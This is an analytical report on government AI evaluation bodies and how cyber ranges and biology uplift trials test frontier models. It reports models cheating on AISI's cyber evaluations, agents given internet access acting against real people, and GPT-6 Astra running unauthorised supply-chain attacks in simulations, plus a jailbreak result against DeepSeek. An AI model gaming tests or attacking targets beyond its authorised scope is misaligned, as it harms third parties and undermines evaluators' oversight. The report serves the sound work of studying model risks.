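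In a partnership with Scale AI, the government chose chemistry as the subject and Scale built DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale's Max Fenkell said that the company contributed its skill in building tests and the government contributed its knowledge of risks. He added that the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

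The division is sensible, but it leaves much of the work to people the government does not employ. Scale also has ties to the industry being tested, because Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of the company in June 2025. Publishing who selected the questions and what other work they do for AI developers would help outsiders judge whether this matters.

CAISI's position became less secure in 2026. The June executive order gave NIST only a consulting role in designing the NSA's classified benchmark and the arrangements for early access to models. The accompanying memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is addressed to 15 senior officials, but not to the commerce secretary.

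By late October 2026 CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change fits President Trump's order to rename AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, found that the order was also reshaping NASA's communications and digital systems. NIST still describes the centre as industry's main contact in government for testing, which was already part of its job in 2024.

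### France and the European Union

In January 2025, France created the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA in French). The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, steers the institute together with a directorate of the economy ministry.

France's INESIA is a partnership of existing bodies and has no legal identity of its own. Its founding members were the national cyber security agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government unit that studies digital platforms. Their experts stay with their own employers, as on the American panel, but a security body helps direct INESIA's work.

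ANSSI belongs to the same secretariat and does not spy on foreign countries, whereas Britain's NCSC is part of a signals intelligence agency. French cyber defenders may therefore find it easier to work openly with companies and universities, but they have to ask another agency for intelligence that NCSC staff could get from colleagues. None of INESIA's founding members specialises in biology, so INESIA looks better equipped to study hacking than biological weapons.

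The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the most capable AI models under the AI Act. The Commission can demand information from developers, test their models and fine them, powers that neither AISI nor CAISI has. But the EU treaties and the AI Act leave national security to member states, and the treaties let any government withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

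The AI Office therefore has to work without an intelligence agency of its own, or a right to see what the member states' agencies know, when it judges whether a company is controlling the risk of cyber attacks or biological weapons. It can ask governments to cooperate, consult a panel of independent scientists or pay contractors. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million in contracts for technical help with AI safety, including work on cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Contractors can provide good tests, but they are unlikely to have a member state's latest intelligence about who might misuse a model.

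### Too few people, and long waits for clearance

In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a plan from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and two partner organisations, O'Brien, Williams and colleagues warn that the US government usually takes months to hire people, while a crisis could require experts within days. They found that the government had some capable AI security teams, but these were often small and overstretched, and most of the relevant experts worked outside government.

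Security clearances cause much of the delay. In 2025 an American top secret clearance typically took about eight months. The United States normally clears only its own citizens, and in Britain, applicants for the most thorough checks usually need to have lived in the country for ten years. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in 2023 that the British government's vetting service had been missing its targets for those checks. The service is now moving to a new agency linked to the Cabinet Office in the July 2026 reorganisation.

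AI companies and universities recruit worldwide, and so does AISI, whose red team has an American leader. Many excellent candidates for an AI institute would therefore struggle to get the highest clearance. The institute can give them unclassified work, but it then needs cleared staff to take their findings into classified discussions and bring back whatever can be shared with them.

Pay is also a problem. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many of them turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, according to The New York Times, and some call their time in government a "tour of duty". A government can't assume that enough people will keep taking pay cuts out of duty, or that they will stay once they have learned how the agencies operate.

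CAISI has less money than AISI. The New York Times put CAISI's 2026 budget at about $10 million, compared with £360 million in government backing for AISI. The £360 million is not a yearly budget, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* put CAISI's budget at roughly a tenth of AISI's in 2025. It recommended spending $67 million to $155 million a year on a larger centre with higher pay, special hiring powers and 80 to 150 technical staff. The gap may widen, because the British government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The government also promised £100 million for a national laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, which may compete with AISI for the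 same biologists.

Even with more money, governments cannot quickly train people who understand both AI and a field such as virology or hacking. Horizon calls specialists in both AI and cyber security extremely scarce, and encourages people who know one field to learn the other. Horizon recruits for government placements, so it has a reason to stress the shortage, but O'Brien and colleagues also found that federal teams lacked expertise across several fields. Until more people have both skills, an institute can pair a biologist with an AI researcher, as long as each knows enough to notice when the other has misunderstood the problem.

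Governments can also lose specialists faster than they find them. Horizon reported that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in the year to June 2026 and was on its third acting director. That same month, the president's executive order gave the agency more duties, including helping to lead work on the classified benchmark and getting cyber defence tools to local governments and infrastructure operators. Those who left may not all have been AI or cyber experts, but a smaller agency with more duties will find it harder to lend good people to a panel such as TRAINS.

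### Proposed remedies

O'Brien and colleagues want the government to prepare before a crisis. Agencies would first list the AI security experts they already have. A "National AI Reserve Corps" would then recruit outside experts and put them through security clearance in advance, so they could start work as soon as they were needed. Agencies would also sign contracts with outside organisations that they could activate at short notice.

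They also recommend faster clearances, better government recruiters and a change to the rules for borrowing staff. An American law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets agencies borrow people from universities, local governments and some non-profit organisations, but not from ordinary companies, which excludes much of the AI industry. Changing the law would let in more experts, but it would also make conflicts of interest more common, since an employee of one AI company might test a competitor's model.

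Avoiding such a conflict can be expensive. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his shares after joining the British Taskforce. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and approaching $900 billion by May 2026. Few people would give up that much for a few weeks of emergency work, so a reserve would probably have to recuse members from cases involving their employers or investments instead of making them sell.

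The US Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal civilian workforce, launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for terms of up to two years. The June 2026 executive order directed the office to use the programme to hire more cyber security staff. The Tech Force can bring in good programmers, but someone starting a career is unlikely to know how a hostile state's hackers behave or why a weapons programme failed. Experienced specialists would have to teach these recruits, many of whom could leave soon afterwards.

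The other remedy resembles the reserve corps that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, also from June 2026, established an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of "top non-governmental experts" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). The Office of Personnel Management has to set it up, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Horizon describes it as a vetted pool that the government can call on when needed.

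Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* notes that the memorandum does not explain how the reserve will work. It says it is unclear on what terms the government would use private experts and their companies' confidential knowledge. By December 2026 there was no public sign that the reserve had recruited anyone. If the government doesn't start vetting members until an emergency, they will face the same delays as everyone else.

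## How security expertise shapes tests of AI hacking ability

Security specialists shape a hacking test mostly before any AI model takes it. They choose the attack, decide where it starts and what counts as progress, and judge how hard the attack would be for a person.

AISI first tested models' hacking skills in 2023 by having staff question them in a chat window. It then used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public, succeeded 73% of the time.

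These puzzles test one skill at a time, whereas an intruder in a company's network may need dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a cyber range called The Last Ones, in which a model must carry out a long attack from beginning to end.

### From threat model to range

The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected database. Along the way, the model has to find weaknesses, steal login details and move from one machine to the next.

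The AI model starts with access to the network, as an attacker would after buying a stolen password or tricking an employee. The test therefore leaves out the initial break-in, the stage best documented in the NCSC's incident records. Someone who knows how criminals divide up their work can judge whether this is a sensible place to start. It is realistic for at least some attackers, because criminals sell each other access to companies they have already broken into.

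Security specialists also choose the route an attack follows through a range. SpecterOps, the security company that helped build Zero Energy, also helped AISI design and build its earlier ranges. SpecterOps says in *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page advertising this service, that it bases its scenarios on attacks its staff have carried out on real clients' networks. An AI researcher who invented an attack might include steps that no intruder would bother with. But clients who pay for this kind of testing may have better defences than a school or a small firm, and the routes reflect how people attack, which may differ from how an AI model would attack.

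The builders of The Last Ones planted weaknesses that form a complete path to the database. This ensured that the test was solvable and let them measure how far each model got. A real network may have no such path, so the range is probably easier to attack than a network whose owners have worked hard to remove weaknesses.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the path. This estimate helps ministers understand what a model has done, since most of them understand half a week of skilled work but not "step 22". However, someone who has attacked many similar networks might be much faster.

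### Tools, budget and internet access

A model needs software that lets it act. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original set-up for The Last Ones, where a standard agent program let the model choose an action, see the result and choose again. The testers also supplied ordinary security-testing tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

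The token budget affects how well a model does on a test. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. A specialist can help set a realistic limit by estimating what an attacker would pay. For example, a ransomware gang hoping for a million-dollar payment would have good reason to keep spending long after the $20 at which a bored teenager might give up.

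Realistic tools can also make a test dangerous. In one set of tests, AISI gave agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI reported that the instructions named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. Some agents then acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

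AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October 2026 it was able to resume most of its testing, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The NCSC supported this work, so NCSC specialists now help AISI contain its tests as well as make them realistic.

### What ten attempts can settle

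Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI reported in April 2026 that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

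Ten attempts are too few to be sure that six successes are really twice as good as three. The table gives a 95% interval for each result, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The calculation assumes that every attempt had the same chance of success and that no attempt affected another.

| Model | Attempts that finished The Last Ones | 95% interval for the true success rate |
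|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The two intervals for Mythos Preview overlap a great deal. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version is probably better, especially since it also did better on another range, but these 20 attempts alone do not prove it.

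More attempts would narrow the interval. With 30 successes in 100, it would be roughly 21–40%. A typical successful run by one model on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000, which a government can afford.

Counting steps also gets more information from each attempt, because a model that fails at step 30 has done more than one that fails at step three. The average number of steps completed can mislead, though, because some steps are much harder than others, and a model that completes 31 easy steps but always fails at a hard one never steals the data.

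A second AISI range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network, so its failure to finish gave AISI little information about whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

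Testers also have to check how a model succeeded. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer through a mistake in the test, for example, may not have the skill the testers wanted to measure. Someone with hacking experience can read the record of a run and tell a clever attack from a lucky accident, but a run of 100 million tokens is too long for anyone to read in full.

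### How fast models are improving

AISI measures the trend with a separate set of shorter tasks, because it had only two ranges in May 2026. Its staff assign each task a human completion time, then work out the longest task a model can complete with a given reliability, which they call the model's time horizon. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

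In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow almost threefold at the slower rate, to about 45 minutes, and almost sixfold at the faster rate, to about an hour and a half.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI said it could not tell whether these results were exceptions or the start of faster progress.

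These estimates depend on how well specialists judge how long each task takes a human. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Overestimating every time by the same proportion would not change the doubling time, which depends only on the ratio between horizons. Errors concentrated in the longest tasks would change it, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the tasks could no longer measure how much better it was.

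AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any one earlier model. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software engineering tests by METR, a research non-profit. The two organisations used different tasks, so their similar results make it less likely that the trend comes from something peculiar to AISI's tasks.

In September 2026, AISI reported findings about how GPT-6 Astra behaved, rather than how well it could hack. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers that the target trusts, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) put the rate at 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.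 This is not misuse, since nobody asked for the attacks, but it means that testers can't assume a capable model will stay on the route they planned.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the American testing centre, has tested several open-weight models from Chinese companies. Anyone can download and run these models, so if one turned out to be very good at hacking, its developer could not withdraw the copies already downloaded.

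For its first evaluation, in September 2025, CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of these tests were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more of the cyber and software engineering tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

CAISI also tested how easily an outsider could manipulate the models. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers ran DeepSeek's models on their own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The result is therefore a fair test of what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy, but it provides little evidence about any extra filters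 on the company's online service.

The next table shows some of the cyber results from this and later evaluations. The tests differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Chinese model and developer | Evaluation published | Cyber test | Chinese model | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | September 2025 | Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | 40% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
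| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | Cybench | 40% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | May 2026 | 285 difficult hacking puzzles | 32% | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | The Last Ones, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 (most capable models) |

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on a second cyber test, well above DeepSeek V3.1's 36.7% but below GPT-5's 65.6%. An evaluator using only one benchmark would have seen either no progress or a great deal, depending on the benchmark.

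CAISI combined many tests into one measure using a method that examiners use to compare students who answer different questions. The method gives each model a skill level, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). This chance is 50% when skill equals difficulty, and it rises with skill.

On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 would solve it about six times in ten.

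CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably more accurate because CAISI used some private tests, which a developer cannot train its model to pass in advance.

Cyber counted for only a fifth of CAISI's overall score, alongside mathematics, science, reasoning and software engineering. When the UK's AI Security Institute looked at cyber alone, it put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind. A policymaker worried about hacking should use the British figure, which implies less time to prepare.

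In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, well short of the best American models, but finished one attempt in ten, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The American models were tested with their safeguards off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so ordinary users could get much closer to its measured ability than users of the American models could to theirs.

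The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, control of the target computer, while the most capable models did so for 20 flaws on average. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra was released that September with a perfect score on the benchmark. ExploitBench therefore cannot measure any further progress by later models.

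CAISI's first DeepSeek report could be criticized for serving competition policy as well as security, because much of it had little to do with hacking or weapons. CAISI reported that one American model was 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, and that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen sharply.

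Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the phrase "adversary AI". Assessing international AI competition is also one of CAISI's official tasks, which shows that the evaluation had more than one purpose.

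A test's scores can be accurate even when they are presented in political language, and a company choosing a model has good reason to care about bias and manipulation. The more serious danger is that an agency whose department promotes American industry will choose tests that favour American models. CAISI reduced this danger in 2026 by committing to a set of benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that did not support Lutnick's case. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber, and the British institute was not responsible for promoting American industry.

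### Missing defenders and harder ranges

The Last Ones range has no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded from the April tests that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no route through it, so they could not be sure that anyone would find one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two models succeeded in every completed run.

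Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. The Jakarta Post reported just over five hours for the newer model, which may refer to its fastest run. Both models formed theories about how the network worked, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges.

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team responded to warnings. A Windows feature that helps protect login secrets was off because it did not work well inside the simulation. Both gaps made the attack easier. But the network had no forgotten old equipment or careless users, which intruders often exploit. It also ran entirely on the fictional company's own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services, which have different weaknesses.

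NCSC specialists are useful here because they have seen many real networks. The agency's Peter Haigh said Zero Energy may be more secure than many of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, though this was his judgement and not a measured result.

A private test of GPT-6 Astra had less alarming results. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that Astra could consistently discover and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This does not contradict AISI's result, because testers have no shared definition of "hardened". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also gave Astra 52% for evasion, the ability to avoid detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

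Astra therefore seems to have become much better at breaking in but no better at hiding. Zero Energy rewarded breaking in and barely tested whether a model could avoid detection. On a network where people watch for intruders and respond quickly, the difference between the two models might be much smaller.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results describe what a state or criminal group could do if it got round those safeguards. The results may soon apply to open-weight models too, since Haigh expects some that are as capable as Astra to appear during 2027.

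British officials working on cyber defence for government acknowledge in *When AI leaves the lab* that simulations give only a limited understanding of how models perform in real use.

### Project Glasswing and the tests on classified systems

American intelligence agencies have tested an AI model on real systems of their own. In June 2026, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that the agencies had worked with Anthropic to try its Mythos model on highly sensitive government systems. They did this through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic initiative that brings companies together to protect critical software from the damage Mythos could do.

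Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had already mentioned the tests at a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks, citing General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

The official gave a more limited account than Warner, who spoke of almost all the systems. The official said that Mythos had identified "certain" vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time.

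Both accounts are hard to check. Warner was repeating what he said Rudd had told others, in a brief remark at a hearing on another subject, and may have left out qualifications. The official was anonymous and had reason not to make the government's most secret networks look weak. The NSA, which is now helping to build its own classified benchmark, declined to comment, as did Anthropic. The public evidence supports the conclusion that Mythos quickly found some real weaknesses, but not that it took control of most classified systems.

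Testing on real systems avoids the main weakness of a cyber range, which is that it has been simplified for the test. But outsiders still need to know where Mythos started, how much people helped it and whether defenders were trying to stop it. Classified networks are usually separate from the public internet, so a model that testers place inside one starts past a barrier that would stop most attackers.

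The same month, more than 100 security experts and company leaders told the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". They wanted the government to lift restrictions on the models, so they had an interest in playing down the danger. The agencies could test the claim by comparing the Mythos models with another AI model and a skilled human team, giving each the same systems to attack, the same starting access and the same number of hours.

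## How security expertise shapes tests of biological misuse

Tests for biological misuse can cover only some of the steps toward a weapon. The cheapest test is a set of written questions. In more realistic tests, specialists probe a model in conversation or grade plans that people write with its help. The most realistic and expensive test is a laboratory trial, in which people do practical work with harmless substitutes.

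### Written questions and expert probing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has private question sets in biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. For comparison, people with doctorates or similar experience also answered the questions, averaging 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024, and the best models now score up to 60% higher than the biologists did.

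Some of the questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask how to fix it. On these questions, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts. The result matters because beginners usually need help when something goes wrong. However, the scores may overstate how much a model would help them, because the person who wrote the question already knew which details mattered, while a beginner looking at a cloudy dish may not know what to mention.

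In expert probing, a specialist questions the model freely. A virologist can ask follow-up questions, notice a confident mistake and press on the points where beginners usually fail. One good answer to a dangerous question proves that the model can give that help. It doesn't show how many ordinary users would get it, because most of them would not know what to ask. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, make this criticism of relying on expert probing alone. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

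Specialists' time is also expensive. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to automate grading in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*. AISI already uses AI models as graders for much of its work. A specialist still has to check the grader, which takes less time but requires the ability to recognise a wrong answer that sounds right.

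### Planning tasks

In a planning task, a person or a model writes a plan for a long piece of laboratory work. Specialists decide what a workable plan must contain. AISI scores plans out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential part is missing. Because a plan can read well and still fail, its staff also tried some of the plans in a laboratory to check that the scores were valid.

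AISI asked people without a scientific background to plan a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The ratio of probabilities is smaller. For example, if one in ten people with only the internet had written a feasible plan, about one in three people with AI would have.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a different result for a similar task. AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across a range of computer-based biology tests. On a long virology planning task, however, novices with AI averaged 0.53 and those without it averaged 0.58, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two studies used different tasks and grading, so they do not directly contradict each other, but a government that had seen only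 one could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

An earlier RAND experiment, published in 2024, also found no significant difference. Fifteen teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and specialists judged whether the plans could work. The models sometimes refused to help, so the experiment tested their safeguards as well as their knowledge. They dated from the summer of 2023, and the results are weak evidence about models released since.

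### The Los Alamos pilot

Someone with a good plan must still carry out the laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory of whether AI helps beginners do this work. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory were given a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

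Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Even if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished. A chemical check then confirmed the intended product for only three people with AI and two without.

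Specialists helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the result harder to interpret because a lone attacker would have no such help. The team acknowledged this and thought such studies should focus on how people fail. For example, in an early version of the experiment, a chatbot that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also set out what makes a good test task. It must be safe even if the participant makes every likely mistake, and it should resemble something a particular kind of attacker would need to do. Very few people should be able to complete it without AI, or AI will have little room to help. It should have separate parts, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Wherever possible, an instrument should measure success. Choosing such a task is probably the specialist's most important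 contribution. The Los Alamos task was too easy, because most participants without AI eventually finished it.

### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, run between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

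The participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Their five tasks required skills similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so that nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous.

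The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that was far from statistically significant.

The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. AI users also got further in general, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

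AI helped less with assembling DNA. The models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong supplies. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as everyone else's.

Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, they estimated that AI made success 1.3 times as likely, with a similarly wide interval.

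### Why the trial shows neither safety nor danger

The completion rates of 5.2% and 6.6% do not prove that AI doesn't help, because only nine people completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completion, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the research team's summary, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is about the strongest conclusion the evidence supports.

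The models are also old now, and the participants had only four hours of training with them. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have got them better advice. A patient attacker could practise for longer, use a newer model and connect it to specialised software.

But the trial doesn't show that AI would let a novice make a weapon either. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Participants never had to combine the tasks into one project, and the DNA task was simpler than its real-world equivalent. Being 1.4 times as likely to succeed at one exercise doesn't mean a novice could make, store and release a pathogen. Both groups also rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

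Specialists greatly overestimated how many participants would complete the trial's core tasks. The researchers designed the trial on the assumption that about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group would do so, while a separate panel of biologists and expert forecasters predicted 27% and 12%.

Experienced scientists also misjudged which tasks beginners would find hard. Growing cells is a standard example of a task that requires tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Far more people than expected failed at assembling DNA and at producing the virus. These misjudgments should worry anyone who designs tests around a supposed bottleneck.

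A board that included biosecurity, virology and national security experts advised on the trial's design. One member was Kathleen Vogel, whose research on tacit knowledge had made her sceptical of claims that anyone could build a virus. The board also approved publication after considering the risk that the paper might help someone cause harm. Scientists had disagreed about the same question in influenza research a decade earlier.

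The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several large AI companies, helped fund the trial, and company employees helped design and run it. These companies would have benefited from a reassuring result. The researchers reduced the risk of bias by registering their main question in advance and by not letting the people who judged the samples know who had used AI.

### How AISI's results compare

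AISI draws a more worrying conclusion from its own laboratory work, reporting that novices can succeed at hard tasks when they have an AI model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers, and no success rate for people without AI, so nobody outside AISI can work out how much difference the model made.

In the Boston trial, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to test this. Even where heavy users do better, the model may not be the reason, because a determined person may both ask it more questions and work more carefully in the lab.

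AISI, Hong and colleagues, and the Los Alamos team could all be right, since they used different tasks and models. But across the published tests, AI's advantage appears largest on written tests and smaller or less certain in the laboratory, so governments should be careful about treating a high score on a written test as a measure of danger. AISI says it hopes to publish more of its laboratory findings, which would help show how large the gap is.

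### Why the National Academies and RAND disagree

In March 2025 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a fairly reassuring assessment. At the Defense Department's request, they had studied AI-enabled biological tools. These are specialised models, distinct from chatbots, that work with biological data such as genetic sequences or protein structures.

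The report found that such tools could design fairly simple things, including harmful molecules, but could not design a new virus from scratch. The best argument for this view is that the data needed to train a tool to do so doesn't exist. The National Academies note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment. Nobody has a comparable collection showing how changes to a virus affect the disease it causes in people, and more computing power alone can't make up for that.

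Someone also has to physically make what was designed and test whether it works. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* says that a design that looks dangerous on a screen may do nothing in the real world.

Brent and McKelvey, who studied chatbots at RAND, begin their argument with an attacker who copies a known pathogen and so can use information that scientists have already published. The difficulty is carrying out the work successfully, and they think a chatbot can help with much of that.

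One of their cases is the Norwegian extremist who killed 77 people in 2011. He had no training in chemistry but taught himself to make explosives, working alone on a farm from instructions he found online. The two researchers also point to scientists' efforts to write down how to make viruses in enough detail for others to follow. They offer both as evidence that people can put much of this skill into words.

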